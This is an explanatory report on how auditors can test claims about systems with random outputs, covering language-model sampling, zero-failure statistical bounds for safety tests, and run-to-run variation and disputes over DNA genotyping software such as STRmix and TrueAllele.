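# How auditors can verify claims about AI systems whose outputs vary by design

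## Systems that vary by design, and what can be claimed about them

Some computer programs give different outputs for the same input because their designers put random draws into them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work this way. A person who sends the same prompt twice will usually get differently worded answers, which sometimes disagree. Much of the probabilistic genotyping software that crime laboratories use to assess whether a person contributed to a DNA sample also works this way. One such program, Kongoh, calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the person contributed, divided by the probability if they did not. A ratio above 1 favours contribution. In *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation*, Manabe, Morimoto and colleagues (2017), who wrote Kongoh, ran it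 twice on the same mixture of several people's DNA and got ratios of 3.33 billion and 983 million.

Such variation by design makes it harder for an auditor, a person or body outside the developer, to check the developer's claims. One run (one execution of the program on one input) shows what the system did once, which neither confirms nor refutes a claim about what it does in general. Courts and forensic scientists have argued over this problem in DNA software for more than a decade. AI developers now claim that their systems do not do a given harmful thing, or do it no more often than a stated rate, and these safety claims are hard to check for much the same reason.

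### How a language model draws its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process in which the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and a sampling algorithm then uses the scores to choose one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

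A setting called temperature controls how often lower-scoring tokens are drawn. If token *i* has score *s_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is exp(*s_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. In a vocabulary of only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token comes up 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

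The draws come from a random-number generator, a deterministic procedure that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Most current serving software adds to each token's score a random number multiplied by the temperature, then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of being picked exactly the probability given above. Fixing the seed fixes the random numbers, so identical scores must lead to the same token. An auditor who has the seed can therefore replay a draw that looked random to the user.

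### Why two runs differ

Even at temperature 0, where there are no random draws, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one input at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors also alters a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can redirect a long chain of thought. This variation is unintended, and engineers can remove most of it on fixed hardware.

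Sometimes the system itself has changed and nobody has told the user. Karvonen and colleagues give two examples. A bug at Anthropic kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody detected it for weeks, even though Thai and Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. In the other example, Moonshot AI compared outside companies that served its Kimi K2 model. Some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation (a trusted copy of the model and its software) on a coarse measure of how the model called external tools.

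Studies of DNA software show how an experimenter can separate these causes. Riman, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo*, had three laboratories interpret the same files with the same software version and settings, varying only the seed and the computer. The likelihood ratios differed between runs, but changing the computer contributed nothing, so the differences came from the random draws. A change of version can also alter results, even when the developer announces it. Bright, Morawitz and colleagues (2022), in *Regression test of various versions of STRmix*, compared versions 2.5 and 2.9 of a widely used program on 178 comparisons with true contributors. Most results barely changed, but one likelihood ratio fell from 13.8 million to 2,290. Three others were exactly zero in the older version, which wrongly excluded someone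 whose DNA was in the sample, but were above zero in the newer one. An auditor who did not know which version had run could easily mistake a change that large for random variation.

### Randomness as a shortcut and randomness as the product

DNA software uses random sampling to save time. Once the analyst has settled the data, the statistical model and the settings, the likelihood ratio has a single exact value. Computing it would mean summing over every combination of genotypes and every plausible value of quantities such as how much DNA each person left and how far it has degraded. According to *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, TrueAllele, another leading program, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) because there are so many possibilities. MCMC estimates probabilities by taking many random steps through the possible explanations. As Susik, Schönborn and Sbalzarini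 (2022) point out in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with strict convergence criteria reduces run-to-run variability*, a laboratory could in theory achieve perfect precision by doing the full calculation, however long it took. So when two runs disagree, at least one of them differs from the exact value, and longer runs should bring them closer together.

But the target is fixed only for a given model. *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (Bright, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) states that there is no true likelihood ratio, just as there is no true model. Two programs built on different assumptions could each match their own target exactly and still produce different ratios.

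A language model's answers vary because the developer wants them to, since a request for a poem or a business plan has many good answers. Those answers do not converge on a single value with more runs, and nobody can average them. But as long as the system does not change, the probability distribution over answers to a given prompt stays fixed, including the probability of a harmful answer. An auditor can estimate that probability by running the prompt many times. Testing at temperature 0 makes the output nearly repeatable, but it does not remove the need for repeated runs. If customers use the model at temperature 1, the auditor has tested a setting they do not use, and may never see an answer that comes up once in a thousand runs at theirs.

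*A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* records the complaint that if a rerun would give a different value, perhaps a court should accept none of the values. This has some force against DNA software, where the variation is error. But a laboratory can measure the size of that error, and whether it matters depends on the case. A factor of three hardly matters when the likelihood ratio is in the billions, but it matters a good deal at 600, because tripling that ratio changes its description under European forensic guidance from "moderately strong support" (100 to 1,000) to "strong support" (1,000 to 10,000). The complaint doesn't apply to a language model, because its designers intended its answers to vary. It makes more sense to ask how often the model gives a bad answer.

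### Four claims and what would refute them

The most basic claim a developer or provider can make is that the stated model ran, in the stated version and with the stated settings. Karvonen and colleagues treat this claim as a testable hypothesis. A specification lists the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. The auditor recomputes the output on a reference implementation and rejects the claim if the discrepancies are larger than harmless rounding would produce. Passing this test shows the auditor which system ran, but not whether it is safe.

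A developer may also claim that results repeat within a stated margin, which reruns with fresh seeds can refute. The two Kongoh results differ by a factor of 3.4, which refutes a claim of agreement within a factor of two but is compatible with a claim of agreement within a factor of ten. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, repeated STRmix calculations on one pair of real casework samples without changing the settings and got very different results, which they attributed to runs too short for the method to settle. They had picked that pair because it had already shown the largest discrepancy in their data, so the finding shows that large differences occur but not how common they are. Repeatability is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. As Bright and colleagues observe in their 2019 STRmix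 exercise, laboratories would agree perfectly if they all reported a likelihood ratio of 1 in every case.

The claim that a failure occurs below a stated rate needs a different kind of evidence, because somebody has to know what counts as a failure. DNA software is tested in a validation study, which uses samples whose true answer is known. One result is the false-positive rate, the share of non-contributors whom the software wrongly supports as contributors. For a language model, a person or another program has to judge each output. A single failure refutes the claim "never" but not the claim "less than once in a thousand". In 1,000 independent trials, four or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were one in a thousand, so an auditor who finds four has good evidence that the second claim is false.

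Even a well-measured failure rate describes only the inputs it was measured on, so the claim that it holds in real use goes beyond the measurement. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites more than 20 factors that affect how well DNA software performs, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and the presence of close relatives in the sample. The tested range is the set of conditions under which a system has been shown to perform acceptably. A higher failure rate in real use refutes the claim. If an auditor shows only that the real inputs lie outside the tested range, the claim lacks support but could still be true. Language models can easily receive inputs outside that range because their users write whatever they like, and some try to provoke failures.

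### What a record without failures proves

Developers often report that a test found no failures at all. How much that proves depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short. Let *p* be the true probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, the auditor rejects any value of *p* that would make so clean a record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

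*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This upper limit is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence, with seeing no failures in *n* independent trials. At 95% confidence, it is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.99%. To support a claimed rate of one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure, which takes 35 days at one trial per second. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

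Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling an operation safe because no patient in a series was harmed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from language models. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. The largest set compared has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score on it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.14%, or about one in 700. These tests can support a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time, for which 299 trials without a failure are enough, but not claims about rare events.

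These limits assume that the trials are independent draws from the same population of inputs, each with the same overall chance of failure. Repeating one prompt 300 times measures the failure rate for that prompt only. If an auditor runs 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information and the limit is 9.5%, not 1%. Forensic tests have the same weakness. Manabe and colleagues compared 100 simulated non-contributors with each of 18 mixtures, but the resulting 1,800 comparisons are not 1,800 independent trials because they share people and mixtures.

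Readers often can't do this calculation from published AI results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI companies had reported. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Google's report on its Gemini model counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Neither count can be used as *n* in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials may not even mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded.

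### What a court decides when it admits such evidence

American courts have had to rule on DNA software without settling most of these questions, because the legal question is narrower. A judge decides whether expert evidence is admissible before a jury hears it, and Abebe and colleagues describe the two leading tests. Under *Frye*, named after a 1923 case, the method must be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance" in its field. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge has more latitude and weighs whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

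A program's output can pass either the *Daubert* or the *Frye* test without being correct. The rules of evidence favour admitting evidence and trusting jurors to discount what is weak, and appeal courts give trial judges wide discretion over the decision. A ruling that the output is admissible therefore means only that a jury may hear it. *Daubert* at least directs judges to consider the error rate, but it sets no maximum rate and no minimum number of test runs. A *Frye* court can admit a program because specialists use it, even if no one has measured how it performs on samples like the one in the case.

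## Run-to-run variation in DNA software

The easiest part of a DNA program's performance to measure is how much its answer changes between runs. A laboratory only has to run the same file several times with different seeds, and it doesn't need to know who actually contributed to the sample. The changes are tiny for some samples and large enough to matter for others because of how the program arrives at its answer.

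### From a mixture to a likelihood ratio

A DNA mixture is a sample that contains DNA from two or more people. Laboratories look at about 20 loci, places on the genome where a short piece of DNA repeats a different number of times in different people. Each version of a locus is an allele, named for its number of repeats, and everyone has two alleles per locus, one from each parent. An instrument produces a chart with a peak for each allele it detects, with taller peaks for alleles that are more abundant in the sample. The chart doesn't show which person a peak came from. Chemical copying also adds small false peaks beside the real ones (stutter), and if someone left very little DNA, one of their alleles may be missing from the chart (drop-out).

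Suppose that one locus shows two tall peaks, at alleles 12 and 14, and a short one at 16, and that the analyst assumes two contributors. The person who left most of the DNA probably has the pair 12,14. The other person could have 14,16 or 12,16, with one allele hidden under a tall peak, or could have 16,16. Each way of assigning pairs to the contributors is a genotype set. An MCMC program such as STRmix weighs the sets against each other as follows:

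1. It proposes an explanation of the peaks, usually a small random change to the current one. An explanation consists of a genotype set, each person's share of the DNA, how far the DNA has degraded, and a few other quantities that affect peak heights.
2. It calculates the peak heights that this explanation would produce and scores them against the measured heights. Susik and colleagues, who based their own program on STRmix's published model, allow more scatter for small peaks than for tall ones. A peak at twice its expected height therefore counts heavily against an explanation if the peak is tall, and only a little if it is small.
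3. It accepts or rejects the proposal. It always moves to a better explanation. It moves to a worse one only some of the time: if the new explanation is a quarter as probable as the current one, the chance of moving is a quarter. These occasional backward moves keep the program from settling on the first good explanation it finds.
4. It discards the early part of the run (the burn-in) and counts how much of the remainder it spent at each genotype set. That share is the set's weight. The count includes the turns on which the program stayed put, which New York City's *STRmix glossary* (2024) calls "stays" as opposed to "steps".

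By default, version 2.5 of STRmix ran eight of these random walks, or chains. Each made 100,000 accepted burn-in moves and then 50,000 that counted.

The program then combines the weights into a likelihood ratio:

LR = Σ *w_j* P(*S_j* | *H_p*) / Σ *w_j* P(*S_j* | *H_d*).

Here *w_j* is the weight of genotype set *S_j*, *H_p* is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and *H_d* is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. Under *H_p*, any set that leaves out the suspect's genotype has probability zero. Under *H_d*, the probability of a set depends on how common its alleles are in the population.

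In the example, say the program spends 70% of its time with 14,16 as the second person's pair, 25% with 12,16 and 5% with 16,16, and the suspect has 14,16. If each allele has a frequency of 10%, a random person has a 0.02 probability of having 14,16, the same probability of having 12,16, and a 0.01 probability of having 16,16. The first person's pair is the same in all three sets, so its probability cancels. The likelihood ratio for this locus is 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.01), or about 36. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci to get the final figure.

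### Where the random error collects

The random draws affect the answer through the weights. If a genotype has true weight *w* and the program estimates it from *n* independent draws, the standard error is √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). Successive steps of a chain resemble each other, so *n* should be the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. It can be far smaller than the number of steps.

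With 1,000 effective draws, a weight of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.0145, or 2% of its value, and the likelihood ratio for that locus is off by roughly the same percentage. Over 20 such independent loci, the errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of loci, to about 9%.

But if the suspect's genotype at one locus has a weight of 0.001, a run of 1,000 draws visits it once on average, and the standard error from that locus alone is about 100%. In 37% of such runs, the program never visits the genotype and estimates its weight as zero. Because the program multiplies across loci, the whole likelihood ratio is then zero, however strongly the other loci point to the suspect.

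Longer runs reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many draws. For easy samples, they may not be worth the wait. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, a test of another MCMC program, reports that increasing the number of steps to 400,000 on two- and three-person mixtures lengthened the runs without improving the results.

The variation should therefore be largest where the suspect's genotype explains the peaks poorly, as it does for people who left little or no DNA. Manabe and colleagues found this pattern when they ran Kongoh twice on each mixture. For true contributors, the two results were within a factor of two in 94.4% of mixtures. For non-contributors, they differed by up to a factor of 10.7, but both results in the most divergent pair were below 10⁻¹⁶, so either would have excluded the person. A difference that large would matter more in the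 middle of the scale. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* reports a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of two in duplicate TrueAllele runs on 101 matches, with variation generally greatest at medium likelihood ratios.

### How far apart two runs can be

Riman and colleagues varied only the seed and the computer, which is the cleanest design for measuring run-to-run variation. Their three laboratories were NIST (the US standards institute), the FBI and ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped to develop STRmix. They found that the computer made no difference, so if a defence expert reruns a case on another machine and gets a different figure, the prosecution has little reason to blame the hardware.

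The 2019 exercise by Bright and colleagues indicates how large the variation can be, though it controlled less. 174 analysts from 42 laboratories used STRmix to interpret the same two mixtures. The stronger sample gave likelihood ratios around 10²⁹, which differed by at most a factor of 1.6 after excluding two analysts who had treated the data unusually. The weaker sample contained about a seventh as much DNA, and the suspect was a minor contributor. Analysts who prepared its peaks with the same settings as the organisers got likelihood ratios from about 200,000 to 1.3 million, a factor of six. Some of these analysts used STRmix version 2.4 and others 2.5, and a few ran longer chains, so the random draws may not account for all of the difference.

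Susik and colleagues cite this exercise and an earlier study when they warn that two runs at default settings can differ tenfold. Bright and colleagues describe nearly the same finding more reassuringly, as differences of less than one order of magnitude. The two groups disagree about the cause. Bright and colleagues treat the variation as inherent in MCMC, while Susik and colleagues argue that the programs stop too early.

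To test this, they wrote a sampler that, at every step, adds up the contributions of all the genotype sets it is considering instead of drawing sets at random. This leaves only continuous quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA, to explore by random moves. The sampler picks those moves with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the probability surface, and runs until its chains pass a strict test of agreement. The team ran it 100 times on the weaker sample for each of four ways of preparing the peaks. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was 9 to 11 times smaller than among the STRmix results, and a run took about four minutes on a rented graphics processor. The comparison somewhat favours the new sampler, since its results came from one team with one set-up and the STRmix results came from many analysts and two versions. Even so, it shows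 that a laboratory can use random draws without accepting tenfold variation.

Susik and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how this variation can change what a jury hears. If a program's log₁₀ likelihood ratio averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 73% of its runs would give a ratio above 100 and 8% would give a ratio above 1,000. The same evidence could then get any of three verbal descriptions on the European scale, depending on the seed.

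### Random draws compared with everything else

The software is only the last step in producing a DNA result. In *The Variability in Likelihood Ratios due to Different Mechanisms*, Bright, Stevenson and colleagues (2015) found that MCMC in STRmix caused less variation than copying the DNA, loading and injecting it into the instrument, or the make-up of the database of allele frequencies.

In the 2019 exercise, one setting in the peak-detection software, which rescales the peaks before STRmix analyses them, affected the weaker sample's results much more than the random draws did. With the setting off, the likelihood ratios ranged from about 20,000 to 50,000. With it on, two more of the suspect's alleles rose above the detection threshold, and the ratios ranged from about 500,000 to 4 million. Analysts' judgement can matter even more. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes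 an exercise with LRmix, a simpler program that does not model peak heights directly, in which results for one mixture ranged from 2,600 to 320 trillion. The review attributes most of that range to choices people made before the calculation.

MCMC variation may still matter in a given case. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, lists the main sources of uncertainty in roughly descending order and puts MCMC fourth, above allele-frequency data, which the 2015 study had found to be the larger source. He adds that the amount depends on the profile and that no single statement about it tends to be adequate. Random draws also differ from the other sources in practice, because the laboratory can always run the software again but may have no sample left for a second chemical test.

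### Deciding that a run was long enough

Because nobody knows the exact value, a program can check its answer only indirectly, by testing whether its chains agree. The usual test is the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, which compares the variance of the pooled draws from all chains with the variance within individual chains. Suppose two chains are estimating one person's share of the DNA. Each has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but one centres on 30% and the other on 34%. The variance is 4 within each chain and 8 in the pool, a ratio of 2 (some programs report the square root, 1.4). Once both chains cover the same range of values, the ratio falls to about 1.

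Programs use different thresholds for how close to 1 the diagnostic should be. Susik and colleagues give defaults of 1.2 for STRmix and 1.05 for GenoProof Mixture, a German program. The diagnostic's developers thought values below 1.1 were acceptable for most purposes but not necessarily for critical ones, and later researchers called 1.1 much too high. By default, both programs run for a fixed number of steps and report the value, and the analyst then decides whether to continue.

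A strict threshold does little good if the program applies it to the wrong quantity. STRmix compares the chains' overall likelihood, a single score for how well the explanation fits. When Susik and colleagues applied that criterion to their own sampler, the diagnostic sometimes fell below 1.05 for the likelihood while it was still above 1.2 for individual quantities. The diagnostic cannot monitor genotype sets at all, because they are categories and have no variance. The chains can therefore agree perfectly on how much DNA each person left even if none of them has sampled the correct genotype.

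Susik and Sbalzarini (2023), in *Analysis of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo genotyping algorithm on PROVEDIt mixtures*, reanalysed 428 laboratory-made mixtures that NIST researchers had already run through STRmix. STRmix had returned a likelihood ratio of exactly zero for two people who had contributed DNA. In both cases, one locus gave zero and all the others supported the person having contributed. When the NIST researchers ran STRmix for longer, the ratios became 10^24.9 and 10^9.7. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler, which adds up the genotype sets, gave 10^24.9 and 10^20.1. The large remaining gap in the second case may have other causes, since the two programs model stray peaks differently.

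In the benchmark's 1,257 comparisons with non-contributors, the new sampler wrongly favored inclusion in 13 and STRmix in 17. This doesn't support Buckleton and colleagues' argument that a program that considers such unlikely genotypes would inevitably include more innocent people.

Zeros also occur in casework, where nobody knows for certain who contributed the DNA. Costa and colleagues got a likelihood ratio of zero from STRmix in 17% of their two-person cases and 9% of their three-person cases. Either the mixture lacked some of the person's alleles or the chains had missed the true genotype. They removed the locus that produced the zero and recalculated, which was acceptable for their research but would be risky in a real case. When Susik and Sbalzarini did the same for their two false zeros, the ratios were 10^27.0 and 10^23.4, higher than either program had given with all the loci included.

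A second run doesn't give much protection either. If the genotype's true weight is 0.0001 and each run is equivalent to 1,000 independent draws, 90% of runs will miss the genotype. Two runs will both miss it 82% of the time, and the analyst would then see a weight of zero in both.

Some laboratories use several checks together. *Pushing the Limits of TrueAllele® Casework* (Greenspoon, 2013) describes how Virginia's state laboratory reviewed every TrueAllele analysis for its Gelman–Rubin value, whether the contributors' shares were consistent, and whether the match statistics agreed within two log units (a factor of one hundred). The laboratory compared results for agreement using only runs whose chains it had judged "ideal". That is reasonable, but the resulting figures depend on both the program and the careful review, so another laboratory can expect the same precision only if it reviews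 its runs as strictly.

### Reporting a lower bound

Expert witnesses usually give the court a single likelihood ratio. A laboratory that wants to show the variation can report the range over several runs, or a value that the ratio is unlikely to fall below. STRmix can calculate such a value from one run. It uses the effective sample size to estimate how much the weights would change in a rerun, then calculates how low the ratio could go.

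A 99% lower bound should fall below the true value 99% of the time. STRmix's developers tested two methods for calculating such bounds, including the one in STRmix, in *Testing methods for quantifying Monte Carlo variation for categorical variables* (Bright, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). Neither method reached 99%, and in some cases the coverage was much lower. The bounds were only modestly too high, however, and for one method, lowering them by a factor of 1.7 would have fixed the problem.

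Laboratories also make other allowances in the defendant's favour, such as for uncertainty about allele frequencies. Bright, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the STRmix™ likelihood ratio probability interval coverage considering multiple factors*, tested most of these together with the MCMC bound and found coverage above 99.5%. The test used known donors whose average likelihood ratio was above 1, so it addresses the concern about overstating the evidence against someone who did contribute. It gives little information about non-contributors whom the program wrongly supports as contributors. Their ratio should be below 1, but if the program reports a lower bound of 200, that is still evidence against the wrong person.

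### When repeated runs agree on a wrong answer

Close agreement between runs does not show that the answer is right, because rerunning the software reveals only the part of the error that changes with the seed. A wrong assumption by the analyst, a poor model of the peaks or a programming mistake affects every run in the same way. Averaging 100 independent runs makes the random error ten times smaller but does not reduce these shared errors.

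The weaker sample in the 2019 exercise shows how this can happen. It contained DNA from four people, but in 11 submissions the analysts assumed three. One locus had seven peaks, and three people can have at most six alleles between them. STRmix treated one small peak as a stray, which left exactly six alleles for three people, so no two of them could share one. But the complainant (13,18) and the suspect (13,15) shared allele 13 at that locus, so if the complainant was assumed to be a contributor, the suspect could not be one. Nine of the 11 submissions therefore reported a likelihood ratio of zero for the suspect, whose DNA was in the sample. The other two had left that locus out. Longer chains would not have changed the nine identical results.

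A precise program can also wrongly implicate someone who did not contribute. On a mixture from a NIST exercise, Susik and colleagues' sampler gave one non-contributor an average likelihood ratio of about 430 over ten runs, with the number of contributors correctly set to four. When they set it to three, the same program strongly excluded that person. The organisers had constructed the person's profile to share alleles with the true contributors at every locus, and 74 of the 108 laboratories in the original exercise had also included the person. The calculation need not be faulty, because a correctly computed likelihood ratio will sometimes favour the wrong hypothesis when the data are misleading. More runs would only have made the estimate of 430 more precise. Susik and colleagues could recognise it as misleading because the organisers had made the mixture and knew whose DNA was in it.

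## One DNA sample, two programs, different answers

Repeated runs of one program can agree on a wrong answer, but a second program written by other people might expose the mistake. In a federal drug possession case in California, two laboratories analysed DNA from the outside of a plastic bag at the defendant's request, one using STRmix and the other TrueAllele. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reported that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not being a contributor. TrueAllele's ratio in the same direction was 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population used for the allele frequencies, so the two results differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

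Both results favoured the defendant, and the prosecution tried to keep the DNA evidence out. The judge held a *Daubert* hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

Everyone in the dispute that followed had a stake in it. Thompson had advised the prosecution. Buckleton, the STRmix developer, co-wrote one reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023). Mark Perlin, who invented TrueAllele and owns Cybergenetics, the company that sells it, co-wrote another, *Commentary on: Thompson WC* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024).

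### What each program was given

Instruments measure the height of a DNA peak in relative fluorescence units (rfu). Very low peaks may be noise, so most laboratories discard everything below a fixed analytical threshold. The laboratory that ran STRmix set the threshold at 40 rfu, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele has no such threshold and models the noise instead. It used 210 peaks, ten at each of 21 loci. Two people can have at most four alleles per locus, or 84 across the 21 loci, so at least 126 of those peaks must have been noise or by-products such as stutter.

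Thompson listed the threshold among several causes of the discrepancy. Both groups that replied treat it as the main cause, and both reran STRmix to show this. Cybergenetics tried ten thresholds and reported the results in its poster *All mixed up* (2023). Six of those results are below.

| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | STRmix likelihood ratio | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 1/3.4 | 1/12 |
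| 40 | 24 | 1/14 | 1/24 |
| 30 | 29 | 1/740 | 1/2,400 |
| 20 | 38 | 1/30.5 million | 1/7.3 trillion |
| 10 | 54 | 1/4.8 million | 1/2.2 trillion |
| 0 | 210 | 0 | – |

Kalafut and colleagues lowered the threshold to 25 rfu and got 1/125,000, which shrank the gap with TrueAllele's figure of about 1/1.7 million to a factor of 13. Lowering the threshold added eleven peaks between 25 and 40 rfu, seven of which did not match the defendant. Two loci, D2S441 and D22S1045, had peaks from a second person that did not fit him, and gave ratios of 0.022 and 0.031. Multiplied together, these ratios make the evidence about 1,500 times less probable if he contributed than if he did not.

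The replies are right that the input explains most of the gap. But the programs agree less closely than the replies suggest, because their results came close only when their inputs still differed. When STRmix received as many peaks as TrueAllele had used, it returned zero, an absolute exclusion. Perlin and colleagues leave this out of their letter, which gives 1/30.5 million as the strongest result from the same range of thresholds. A program that relies on a threshold to remove noise will probably mistake some of that noise for alleles once the threshold is gone, so the zero is weak evidence about the defendant.

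TrueAllele's own figure, roughly 1/2,000,000, was also an average of six ratios that ranged from about 1/9,000 to 1/4,000,000,000. Cybergenetics ran the program three times, compared the defendant with each of the two inferred contributors, and averaged the logarithms of the resulting ratios. The ratios varied partly because the two inferred contributors differed and partly because the program uses random draws.

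### The choices behind each number

Thompson also traced the discrepancy to the mixture ratio, meaning how much of the DNA each person left. TrueAllele's three runs estimated a split between 60:40 and 45:55, with wide uncertainty. STRmix estimated about 80:20 with the 40 rfu threshold and 92:8 with the 10 rfu threshold. Cybergenetics objects that 1.7 peaks per locus are too few to estimate a split, a fair objection for the original run. But with more data, the programs' likelihood ratios became similar even though STRmix's estimate of the split moved further from TrueAllele's.

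Thompson also criticizes what he calls an ad hoc procedure by which TrueAllele assigns ratios at some loci. Perlin and colleagues reply that the procedure sets a minimum ratio, or floor, for loci where the program may have sampled the relevant genotype too rarely, and that they based it on a validation study of missing alleles. A floor is a sensible way to stop one badly sampled locus from reducing the product of all the ratios to zero, but it also means that the developers' rule sets the ratio at that locus. Perlin and colleagues add that two genotypes whose supposed zero probability Thompson had tried to explain had probabilities of about 0.0002.

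Both replies identify the same error in his locus-by-locus comparison. STRmix's weights measure how well a genotype set explains the peaks, while TrueAllele's probabilities also reflect how common the genotype is. If a rare and a common genotype explain the peaks equally well, STRmix gives them equal weights but TrueAllele gives the common one a higher probability, so a reader cannot compare the two columns directly.

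The number of contributors is an assumption that both laboratories shared. Thompson thought it wise to rerun the analysis with three people instead of two. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person, even at 10 rfu, but did the calculation. At 25 rfu, the ratio rose from 1/125,000 to 1/20. They then describe a method of averaging the two results:

LR = LR₂ × P(2 contributors | *E*, *H_d*) + LR₃ × P(3 contributors | *E*, *H_d*),

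where *E* is the DNA profile and *H_d* is the hypothesis that the defendant did not contribute. They argue that two contributors are much more probable, so the average should lie near 1/125,000. That holds only if a third contributor is extremely improbable. With a probability of just 1%, the average is about 1/2,000, because the three-person ratio is thousands of times larger. STRmix has its own method for an uncertain number of contributors, and it gave about 1/17,000.

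Even the reported 24 reflects a choice, because it matches the lower bound in the table rather than the ratio itself, which was about 1/14. A lower bound protects a defendant when the ratio is above 1, but Thompson points out that below 1 it overstates the evidence that the person did not contribute. Kalafut and colleagues reply that no guidance covered the point, that STRmix did not offer users an upper bound, and that they would rather report the average anyway. They do not defend the practice on its merits.

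### Whether to show the court several answers

Thompson recommends that analysts repeat the calculation at different thresholds for samples like this one and report any significant change. Kalafut and colleagues object that this cannot show which ratio is best, because nobody knows who contributed to a real sample. They also warn that it invites "LR shopping", in which an analyst changes the settings until they get the number they want. Thompson told them in correspondence that their own rerun had vindicated the idea. They answered that repeating the calculation would be a reasonable way to test the programs, but that a casework analyst has to produce one figure they can justify in court.

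Cybergenetics calls Thompson's article "completely wrong", but agrees with him on this point. In *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024), the company says that anyone who uses STRmix on such samples should disclose results over a range of thresholds. The worry about shopping for thresholds is a good reason to stop analysts from choosing one after seeing the results, but a weaker objection to a laboratory that fixes its list of thresholds beforehand and reports every result. A judge given a range from 1/14 to 1/30.5 million could see how much the result depends on a cut-off that the laboratory had chosen for general use, though not which figure to believe.

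Cybergenetics also says that both programs were right, given their different methods and data. Each may well have calculated correctly from the data it was given. But no one has established whether the defendant's DNA was on the bag, so we can't conclude from this case that either program was right about the sample.

Thompson's *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) does not settle the matter. He declined to debate the science with people who, he said, had attacked him personally in a 103-page reply. He focused on factual claims about himself, including the claim that prosecutors had rejected his report; he says he never wrote one.

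### The Hillary case

Both programs had already analyzed DNA from a New York murder case, in which prosecutors wanted the STRmix result admitted as evidence. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in 2011, and prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. The disputed DNA came from scrapings under the boy's fingernails. The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a contributor.

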